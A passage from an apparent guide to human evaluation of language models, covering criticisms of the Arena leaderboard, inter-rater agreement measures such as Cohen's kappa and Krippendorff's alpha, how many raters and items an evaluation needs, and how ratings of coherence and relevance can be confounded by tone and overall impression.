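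Publishing only the best of several versions' scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are equally good, because every rating includes some luck and the highest probably had the most good luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers' simulations suggest larger gains, but the figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

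LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. By its analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as people vote on the released model. LMArena added that any company could test several versions. It also noted that the two identical copies, which scored 1052 and 1069, have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. Votes on the released model are a better answer, provided enough come in before readers take the score seriously.

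Private testing can also help a company find the version that voters like most, which may not be the version it releases. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, later criticised the operators' first response to the paper on social media because it did not address the practice of testing dozens of models and publishing one score.

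The two sides also disagreed about data. When a company's model answers prompts on the site, the company can collect those prompts and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. They also trained two versions of a model, one without Arena data and one on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. The first had a win rate of 23.5% on a test called ArenaHard, and the second 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react.

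The operators also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from definitions, since the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. Together the two groups account for 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

Another criticism is that models disappear from the comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. If old models are no longer compared with new ones, the ratings depend more on chains of indirect comparisons, such as the one from A through B to C, and these can mislead when preferences are circular or users' prompts change over time.

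Arena has since adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. But Arena still lets a company test several versions and shares those results only with that company, so the public cannot tell how many versions did worse.

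### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In an older set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another in first place, and deleting three changed the top five.

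In both deleted votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Unexpected results like these affect the Bradley-Terry fit the most. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, one loss to that opponent lowers its rating about 19 times as much as one win raises it.

Arena's votes may still be informative. The researchers searched for the most damaging votes, while votes lost by accident would mostly cancel out, and the two GPT-4 versions were already nearly tied. The same method changed the top team in a ranking of professional basketball by deleting 17 of 109,892 games. MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable, and changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and better questions may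 explain this. MT-bench also has only six models, so larger gaps between them may contribute. When models are close, readers can treat a shared place as more accurate than a single winner.

### Results that stay in words

To find patterns in free comments, researchers use qualitative coding. They read the comments, attach a short label (a code) to each point, and group similar codes into themes. For the loan reply, the result might look like this:

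| Comment | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| "The last sentence undoes the first." | Contradiction | Coherence |
| "It tells her to refuse and then to pay." | Contradiction | Coherence |
| "She never said her savings were gone." | Invented excuse | Honesty |
| "It doesn't ask what he needs the money for." | Missing question | Usefulness |

The codes can come from a list written in advance or from the comments themselves. A prepared list makes it easier to compare studies, but it can miss complaints that nobody expected. In either case, a researcher has to decide whether "invented excuse" belongs under honesty or under a separate theme for made-up facts, and another researcher might decide differently.

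One check is to have a second person code the same comments without seeing the first person's codes, and then measure how often the two agree. Agreement shows that the definitions are clear, but not that the themes are the right ones. To check the themes, researchers can look for comments that don't fit them, or ask the raters whether the themes reflect what they meant. They can also publish the comments with their codes so that readers can judge the coding. Counts of codes can miss faults that raters noticed but didn't write down. The counts that Xu and colleagues took from written justifications, for example, measure how often experts mentioned a quality.

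A written result can also be a report on a model as a whole. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such reports. It read a few of another model's answers at a time, described strengths and weaknesses, and merged each description with the previous ones. Each finished report covered about ten subtopics. According to one report, for example, a model understood Newton's laws in general but misidentified pairs of action and reaction. The models are now old, but the researchers' three tests of these reports would also work on reports written by people.

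The first test was whether a report described one model in particular. Another language model received reports on two models, along with both models' answers to three new questions, and had to match the reports to the answers. Random matching would be right half the time. Matching with the reports was right 75% of the time in high school mathematics and 62% in biology, but assuming that the generally stronger model had given the better answers was right 72% and 62% of the time. On these subjects, the reports added little to knowing which model was stronger. They did better on questions about a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals, with 74% against 56%. Four sample answers from each model worked better still, at 90%, partly because they revealed characteristic phrases. When the researchers removed the models' explanations and left only their final choices, the reports worked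 better than the samples.

The second test measured whether the reports were accurate overall. An AI judge compared models using only their reports, and the resulting ratings matched ratings based on the models' actual answers more closely than general ratings from Chatbot Arena did. For the third test, 18 volunteers rated excerpts from the reports for relevance, informativeness and clarity. They gave 230 sets of ratings, and the averages were above 4 out of 5. The volunteers saw each excerpt beside one question and one answer, so they could tell whether it fitted that answer but not whether the whole report left out a serious weakness.

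## How far do raters agree, and what does disagreement mean?

A mean or a majority vote yields a result whether or not the raters agree. The loan reply would have a mean coherence score of 3 whether its three raters gave it 3, 3 and 3 or 1, 3 and 5. Designers therefore measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

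### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge whether 100 replies are coherent. Each calls 90 of them coherent, and their answers combine like this:

| | Rater 2: coherent | Rater 2: not coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: coherent | 83 | 7 |
| Rater 1: not coherent | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 replies, or 86%. But two people who each say "coherent" nine times out of ten will often agree even if neither reads the replies. By chance, both would say "coherent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and "not coherent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

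Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each rater had called 50 replies coherent and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.72.

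The drop from 0.72 to 0.22 makes sense even though the raters disagree about 14 replies in both cases. At least one rater in the table called 17 replies incoherent, but both agreed on only three of those, so their ratings aren't reliable for finding the incoherent replies. The low kappa matters less for estimating the share of replies that are coherent, because both raters put it at 90%.

The same effect appears in real data. In *FFE-HALLU*, a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) had six models translate English idioms into equivalent Persian ones. Two native speakers labelled each answer as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or hallucinated (no such idiom exists). The table shows results for three of the models.

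| Model | Hallucinated answers | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |

Of the six models, Qwen had the highest percentage agreement between raters and the lowest kappa. Solving the kappa formula for pₑ gives a chance agreement of about 90% for Qwen's answers and 50% for GPT-4.1's. Hosseini and colleagues explain that Qwen's fabrications were clear and easy to recognise, whereas stronger models produced more borderline cases. That is plausible, and it means a high percentage can reflect easy items as much as good raters. Qwen's kappa isn't very informative either, because it depends on the roughly one in 17 answers that were not hallucinated.

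The paper reports the same pattern for a task in which models supplied an idiom for a given meaning, with 94.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.58 for Qwen. Those two figures don't fit the paper's finding that about 70% of Qwen's answers in that task were hallucinated, which implies chance agreement of about 54% and a kappa near 0.87.

In its basic form, Cohen's kappa compares two raters and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Fleiss's kappa covers larger groups, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does both, and it also works when some raters skip some items. Its formula starts from disagreement:

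α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. For categories, a pair of ratings counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numeric scales, researchers usually square the difference, so a pair of 4 and 5 counts as 1, and a pair of 1 and 5 counts as 16. Suppose two raters give the first reply 2 and 3, the second 4 and 4, and the third 5 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so Dₒ is 0.67. Across all 15 pairs of the six ratings, the average squared difference, Dₑ, is 2.13. Alpha is 1 − 0.67/2.13, or 0.69, even though the raters gave the same score to only one of the three replies, because their differences were small compared with the differences between the replies.

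Some agreement indices don't correct for how raters use the scale, so they can be high even for poor raters. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), two people rated each of 8,617 texts on four criteria, and their agreement was 0.84 on an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the ratings with the largest spread the scale allows. The ratings averaged 4.33 out of 5, so most were probably near the top. Two raters who tossed coins to choose between 4 and 5 would score above 0.9 on such an index and about 0 on kappa. An r_wg of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the raters were reliable, though they may have been.

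### Agreement on items, on systems and with oneself

Raters can disagree about many individual texts and still agree on which system writes better ones. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, studied systems that turn structured data, such as weather tables and phone specifications, into prose. All three researchers marked the errors in 240 texts from four kinds of system, sorted them into types, and then calculated alpha at three levels.

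| What the raters had to agree on | All errors | Incorrect facts | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words contain an error | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| How many errors a text contains | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.07 |

Part of the disagreement about which words are wrong is trivial. One rater might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", although both have noticed the same error. Comparing the number of errors each rater marks, instead of the exact words, removes that difference. Averaging these counts over a system's texts also removes much of the disagreement about single texts, because a rater who misses an error in one text may mark an extra one in another.

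Averaging can't help if the raters have no shared idea of what they are looking for, and agreement on misleading passages stayed around zero at every level. Agreement about systems was also high partly because the systems differed so much. On weather reports, the best system made 0.78 errors per text and the worst made 3.89. Raters who easily agree about a gap that large might not agree on which of two nearly equal chatbots is better.

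A rater may also disagree with their own earlier judgement, which designers measure by showing some items twice. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts judge answers from an AI assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five of the 35 items were repeats. The experts gave the same label both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Between different experts, the average weighted kappa was 0.59. A rater's self-consistency roughly limits their agreement with others, so much of the disagreement between experts may come from judgements that each of them would change on another day. Both the 82% and the 0.69 are approximate because only five items were repeated.

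An overall coefficient can also hide large differences between criteria. Fleiss's kappa in this study was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clear structure and staying within the assistant's intended scope. When the researchers pooled all four criteria, it was 0.54. They point out that the pooled figure is higher than the average of the four because differences between the criteria also raise it. If all raters know that most answers are clear but many are incomplete, they will seem to agree more, even if they can't agree on which answers are unclear.

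### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they are careless, the instructions are unclear, an item is ambiguous, or they hold different values. A low agreement coefficient doesn't show which cause is responsible. Each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

Careless raters answer without reading properly, and their ratings should be discarded. Designers can detect them with control items on which attentive readers could not reasonably disagree, such as a "reply" that contains only the letters A to E. Repeated items also help, but they don't catch a rater who gives everything a 4, because those ratings are perfectly consistent. Designers sometimes discard the ratings of anyone who often differs from the others, but this also removes careful people with unusual opinions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, recommend testing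 whether raters agree with themselves, or having them pass several rounds of qualification tasks.

Careful, self-consistent raters can still use the labels very differently if the instructions are unclear. In the study by Granqvist and colleagues, the number of answers each expert marked "below target" for scope ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. The researchers attribute this to different readings of the rubric. Designers can check whether the instructions are at fault by asking raters to explain their answers, rewriting the definition and trying it on new items. If agreement rises, the instructions were at least part of the problem.

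Instructions may also lack context. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in which more than half wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two thirds thought knowing the purpose would help. A task's purpose can also change the answers. In an experiment they cite, people were less willing to say an outfit broke a dress code than to say it had the features the code prohibited. Raters of the loan reply might likewise agree that it recommends a lie but hesitate to call it unethical, especially if they think the developer will be penalised.

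Ambiguous items cause disagreement even among careful raters with good instructions. If a woman asks whether to lend her brother money, the reply "Lend him half" could mean half of what he wants or half of what she has. Such disagreement is concentrated on a few items, and the raters' comments describe different readings of the same words. Designers can add missing context or offer "unclear" as an answer. But if the ambiguity is in the model's reply, a real user would face it too, so it may be a fault the benchmark should record.

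Finally, raters may understand the reply in the same way but judge it by different values. Two raters can agree that the woman would be lying about her savings but disagree about whether a white lie to a brother is wrong. Each will probably judge similar cases consistently and be able to give a reason. Clearer instructions can end this disagreement only by telling raters which value to apply. Otherwise, the remedy is to recruit enough of the people whose judgement matters and report how their opinions divide.

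Comparing demographic groups is an unreliable way to identify differences in values. In research on hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues discuss, race was an important predictor of people's ratings, but gender and education were not. Knowing whether people used social media and saw toxic content as a problem also helped greatly in predicting their ratings.

These causes can be hard to separate. Song and colleagues say raters did not agree on which passages were misleading because the category is subjective. But their definition covers any passage likely to cause an incorrect or biased interpretation, and three people could apply it differently even if they shared the same values. The raters would have to discuss specific passages to find out which explanation is right.

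### Noise to remove or information to keep

The traditional view is that every item has one correct label, which raters identify imperfectly. On this view, disagreement is noise, and taking a majority vote or a mean reduces it. This suits many questions. If one of three clinicians overlooks a wrong dose in a model's answer, the dose is still wrong. Some raters are also careless, and someone choosing between two models eventually needs a single result.

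Fleisig and colleagues defend the perspectivist view, which treats disagreement as information. They argue that some questions have no correct label, because reasonable people who fully understand the task can still answer differently. On such questions, a majority vote always discards the less popular opinions, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. The majority opinion among raters may also differ from that among users. American workers on Mechanical Turk, for example, are younger and more often white than the general population.

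They also object to confusing two meanings of bias. A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the group that a text insults may recognise the insult when most other raters miss it, and the average is then less accurate than that person's judgement.

Perspectivism has practical problems, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge several. If designers keep every opinion, they lose the most common way of detecting careless work. They also have to decide which answers are unacceptable, since people may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Most perspectivist research still tests models against majority labels, partly because a model usually gives one answer and few methods exist for judging that answer against a range of opinions. Fleisig and colleagues want designers to state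 whether a task calls for experts, for everyone affected or for something in between. They don't conclude that everyone's opinion should always count equally.

*Whose Values?* (2025) extends the argument to the values that people see expressed in social media posts, and rejects the idea of one correct label. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, add that even when a single truth exists, it may be impossible to measure.

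The loan reply shows why a benchmark may need both views. A rater who sees no contradiction between its first and last sentences has probably misread it, since this is close to a question of fact. Whether the lie is acceptable is a question of values, so a developer would want to know about the outvoted raters too. Designers can't recover individual ratings from a majority, so it is safer to keep the ratings and calculate the majority from them.

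### How many raters and items are needed

To measure the quality of a single item, designers need more raters if the raters agree less. Let r be the average correlation between two raters' scores. The reliability of the mean of k raters, which is how well it would correlate with the mean of another k raters, is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If raters' scores correlate with each other at an average of 0.5, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75. If the average correlation is 0.2, reaching the same reliability takes twelve raters. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, advises that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough, because such ratings tend to correlate at 0.2 or more. It suggests starting with 12 and checking their reliability. Whole replies can vary in more ways than single words, so benchmark designers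 need to check the correlation for their own criterion.

Finding out which of two models is better is a different problem, for which designers calculate statistical power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes power as the probability that a test detects a real effect. Suppose the public prefers model A's reply to model B's in a share p of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally good models, the number of independent votes has to be about

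n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

| True preference for A | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Halving a model's advantage over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. In November 2026, the gap between Arena's top two models implied a preference of 51%. Many evaluations are far too small to detect such differences. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, the median human evaluation used 100 texts. With 100 votes, an evaluation would miss a true preference of 60% about half the time.

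The formula also assumes that votes are independent. Ten people voting on the same pair of replies tend to vote the same way, because they all see the same unusually good or bad reply. If votes on a pair correlate at 0.2, 200 votes, ten on each of 20 pairs, are worth only about 71 independent votes (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

This creates a trade-off between the number of items, N, and the number of ratings per item, K. For a mean score, the squared standard error is approximately

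(variance between items) / N + (variance between ratings of an item) / (N × K).

Suppose the variance between items and the variance between raters of the same item are both 1, and the budget allows 1,000 ratings. The standard error is 0.045 if 1,000 items are rated once each, and 0.105 if 100 items are rated ten times each. Adding items reduces the error from both sources, but adding raters per item reduces only the error from differences between raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

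*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used data in which many people had labelled the same items, for example as toxic or harmless, and simulated comparisons between models that predict such labels. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to distinguish the models on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can be a better use of a fixed budget than rating more items.

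The results differ because the best design depends on the aim. Korn and Welty explain that more items are generally better for matching the majority's label, and more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion. A single rating can't show whether people are divided about a reply. The simulations suggest that the customary three to five raters are too few for questions on which people's values differ. Their numbers can't be applied directly to human-judged benchmarks, though, because the models in them predicted labels and people did not judge the models' outputs.

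Raters' habits further increase the number of ratings needed. A strict rater who judges 20 replies affects all 20 scores, so those ratings are not independent either. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulation based on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When they drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference in accuracy between two models. When they drew raters for a whole batch together, as in the original data collection, they needed 2,500. Designers can limit this problem by capping the number of items each person rates.

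When results depend on the items, the raters and several systems, designers can simulate the evaluation. They assume differences between the systems, generate many artificial sets of judgements and count how often those judgements give the correct ranking. In simulations for *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), 60 participants recovered the correct ranking 87% of the time and 80 participants did so 92% of the time. The researchers recruited 106 participants, who gave 3,180 valid judgements.

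Another option is to collect a large set of judgements and see how small a part of it gives the same ranking. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) did this for synthetic speech in Indian languages, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking. Reaching that threshold took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven. The shorter list may have needed more raters because the threshold is stricter for it. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a ranking of five, which misses the threshold, but only to 0.96 in a ranking of seven, which meets it.

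## What do ratings of coherence and relevance measure?

Raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing. For example, three people might all give the loan reply 2 for coherence because they dislike its advice. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. It is hard to establish for coherence and relevance, partly because researchers use each word for several different qualities.

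### One name, several qualities

For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) searched 578 papers from the main conferences on computer-written text between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 with a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion, and used 204 different names for the criteria. The researchers used each paper's definitions, questions to raters and other details to work out what it had actually assessed, then grouped the evaluations that assessed the same quality, which left 71 criteria.

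Duplicate names are mostly a nuisance, but using one name for different qualities is worse because readers may compare unrelated scores. Papers used "fluency" to mean 15 different things, "readability" 10 and "coherence" eight. The table gives five of the meanings of "coherence", with a guess at how the loan reply would do on each.

| What "coherence" meant | How the loan reply does |
|---|---|
| The content is logical and well structured | Badly, because the last sentence contradicts the first |
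| The information comes in the right order | Well |
| The text flows and has no grammatical errors | Well |
| The text fits what came before it | Well, because it answers her question |
| The content suits the situation | Doubtfully, because it recommends a lie |

The reply could therefore get a high or a low score for coherence without any rater making a mistake. Readers often can't find out which meaning applies, since 279 of the 478 evaluations came without a definition and 311 without the question that raters answered. When nine of the researchers separately classified ten other papers, they agreed little on the criteria (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.12). They revised their guidelines before the final round, but counts such as 71 and 15 are still approximate. The poor agreement also supports their main complaint, that papers rarely make clear what their evaluations measured.

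Some of the same researchers have since extended the 71 criteria to a standard list of 111, using 120 more papers from 2022 to 2024 (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*). They identify a criterion by what counts as a better system in an evaluation. For example, one study timed eight people who booked flights by talking to a computer, and another timed 200 people who used two search algorithms. Both studies measure the same criterion because in each, a better system lets people finish sooner.

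Few evaluations seem to have adopted the standard names. Belz, Mille and colleagues wrote in *Taxonomy of Quality Criteria for Comparable and Repeatable Evaluation of NLP Systems* (2024) that names and definitions still differed widely. Some evaluations show signs of partial use. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-speaking models, organises its criteria according to the scheme by Howcroft and colleagues, and *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, includes a datasheet that asks what type of quality each criterion assesses. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang and colleagues used the taxonomy to sort the criteria in papers from 2020 to 2025, but they had to do the sorting themselves, with the help of language models, because the papers used their own names. Definitions also still overlap. For example, raters for *C3TG* (2025), a method for controlling the style and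 content of generated text, judged fluency partly by "contextual coherence".

### Two summaries of one article

The best-known definitions of coherence and relevance come from *SummEval*, in which Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate computer-written summaries of news articles. *SummEval* defined coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences". A coherent summary is well organised and builds from one sentence to the next, instead of being a "heap of related information". The paper defined relevance as "selection of important content from the source", and told raters to penalise redundant or excess information. Raters also scored fluency, which is the quality of individual sentences, and consistency, which is whether the summary's facts match the article.

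Suppose an article reports that a town council voted on Monday to close a bridge from 1 March until September because inspectors had found cracks in it, and that buses will take another route. Near the end, the article describes the bridge's opening in 1931. Two models summarise it:

> **Summary A:** The bridge opened in 1931. A brass band played at the ceremony, and the mayor was the first to walk across. He later called it the proudest day of his life.

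> **Summary B:** Buses will take another route until September. It closes on 1 March. The council voted for this on Monday, since inspectors had found cracks in the bridge.

Summary A is coherent because each sentence follows from the previous one, but irrelevant because none mentions the closure. Summary B has all the important facts, but the reader doesn't learn what "it" is until the last sentence. Under the SummEval definitions, a careful rater might give Summary A a 5 for coherence and a 1 for relevance, and Summary B a 2 for coherence and a 5 for relevance.

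Suppose the instruction is only "Rate how coherent and relevant the summary is." A rater who cares most about organisation gives A 4 and B 2, and a rater who cares most about content gives A 2 and B 4. Both summaries average 3, so the averages don't show that A is weaker in content and B in organisation. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined at least two criteria in this way. The practice continues in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), which defines coherence and fluency separately but also has raters judge "quality" by how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seems.

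Asking about coherence alone doesn't help if the question is vague. "Does the summary make sense?" could even reverse the scores. A rater who has just read the article may feel that A makes no sense as a summary, but find B clear because they already know that "it" means the bridge.

### What happened in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues collected summaries of 100 articles from 16 models. Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on the four criteria. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see one another's ratings and discussed contested cases, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that increase may be due to conformity, a risk the researchers acknowledged. Even after the second round, the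 experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

The crowd workers' higher initial agreement didn't mean they understood the criteria better. Their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', and they gave each summary similar scores on all four criteria. One summary included the words "caught on camera camera camera" but got its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, whereas the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The workers had apparently noticed that something was wrong and marked the summary down on every criterion.

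Definitions written for older models are still in use, but the ratings no longer separate models as they did. The instructions for AI judges in *SCALES* (2026) copy the definition of relevance word for word, including the sentence about what "annotators were instructed" to penalise. In SummEval, systems' average expert ratings for coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. Fluency was already less informative, with 15 of 17 systems above 4.4. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), a study of text simplification, reports that leading models rarely wrote anything disfluent. Yang and colleagues found that papers on summarisation use fluency less than they used to, and increasingly check for false or missing information.

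Coherence ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) altered the internal activity of three small models and used an AI judge to check whether the answers were still coherent. Of 960 answers, 872 got the highest score, which left little room to detect a difference. Longer documents give models more opportunities to contradict themselves, but raters then have to read all of the text. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), raters saw only the first 35 words of each text and chose the one with better "fluency, naturalness, and coherence". The paper acknowledges that this method can't detect incoherence over longer passages.

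### Overall impression, tone and length

The crowd workers' uniform scores in SummEval suggest a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of individual qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for this directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used 900 texts that summarised news, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error, such as irrelevance, factual mistakes and self-contradiction. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5.

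The researchers sometimes replaced a reply with one that the same model had written for another prompt. A recipe in answer to a question about bicycle repair is irrelevant, but that doesn't make it false or self-contradictory. Raters correctly penalised these replies for irrelevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because raters scored the misplaced reply below the other one in over 97% of pairs. The researchers had also told them to judge each error separately, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and contradiction.

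Hosking and colleagues' raters recognised irrelevance, but it also affected their judgement of contradiction, the error type closest to incoherence. Relevance was easier to judge in this study than in SummEval. The raters were asked whether a reply went off topic or included information irrelevant to the request, and a reply to the wrong prompt obviously does. SummEval's raters had to judge whether a summary included the most important facts from an article, which is harder because a summary can stay on topic while omitting most of them.

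Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone affects the ratings. They instructed models to answer cautiously or assertively, and compared the errors that crowd workers reported with those that the researchers themselves found in a sample. The table shows the share of replies with a factual error, excluding replies in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Crowd workers' estimate | Researchers' estimate |
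|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive replies, while crowd workers found the fewest there. The researchers' counts are rough because they checked at most about 60 replies for each tone and knew what they were testing, but a few misjudged replies could not explain the gap for assertive ones. Tone did not significantly affect how often crowd workers reported irrelevance or contradiction, so the experiment shows that confidence hides false statements, not that it makes a text seem more coherent or relevant.

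Overall ratings are more susceptible to tone. Replies that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good replies may simply sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and that factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also preferred longer replies, until repetition became a problem. As with the votes on Arena, some of that preference may be justified. But raters judging only coherence should ignore how much information a reply contains, and they may not manage to.

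Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer a psychological explanation in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*. People are more likely to believe a statement they can process easily, for instance because it is clearly worded or familiar. Language models write text that is very easy to read, so raters may overestimate how true, complete or useful it is. The researchers worry most about evaluations in which people rate correctness on a scale without checking each claim. They found this practice in 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, and warn that it can make a model look as competent as a doctor.

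Elangovan and colleagues argue from earlier research in psychology and did not run a new experiment on raters. The results from Hosking and colleagues partly fit their argument. Crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors by 20 percentage points when models used simple language and by 14 points when they used complex language, as one would expect if easy text seems truer. With so few expert checks, though, that difference could be chance. Elangovan and colleagues want designers to measure fluency and coherence separately from substance, not to ignore them.

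### Keeping the criteria apart

One remedy is to tell raters what a criterion excludes. For coherence, an instruction might read: "Judge only whether the sentences fit together. Ignore whether the facts are true, whether they are important and whether you like the advice." *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) asked raters to judge how much of a text's meaning had survived, warned them that "This is not a question of fluency", and asked them about fluency in a separate survey. The paper doesn't compare these ratings with ratings collected without the warning, so it doesn't show how much the warning helped. Hosking and colleagues gave their raters similar instructions, and their results suggest that a warning alone is not enough.

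Asking about each quality in a separate survey may help more, especially with different raters. Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who checked for errors to give an overall score. Their scores followed the listed errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Answering one question therefore affects the answer to the next, and a rater who has just marked a summary as irrelevant may find it harder to judge its coherence fairly.

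Instructions about what to ignore also have to be consistent with the rest of the scoring guide. Razdan and Balamurugan first used a guide that told an AI judge to ignore factual correctness when rating coherence, but reserved the top score for answers without hallucinations (invented facts). Their new guide covered only whether an answer was intelligible and its ideas connected. They changed the judge at the same time, so their results don't show what difference the wording made.

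Longer definitions can introduce new confusion. In *HypoEval* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote guidance for rating coherence in SummEval. Under that guidance, a summary earns a 5 if it develops a single theme and adds "rich context and insights", and loses points for abrupt changes in tone. The original definition mentions neither insight nor tone. Detail may also do little to help AI judges. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo either just the name of a criterion or a full definition with a description of each score. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the definition. Some smaller models benefited more from the definition. People might too, but the experiment didn't test that.

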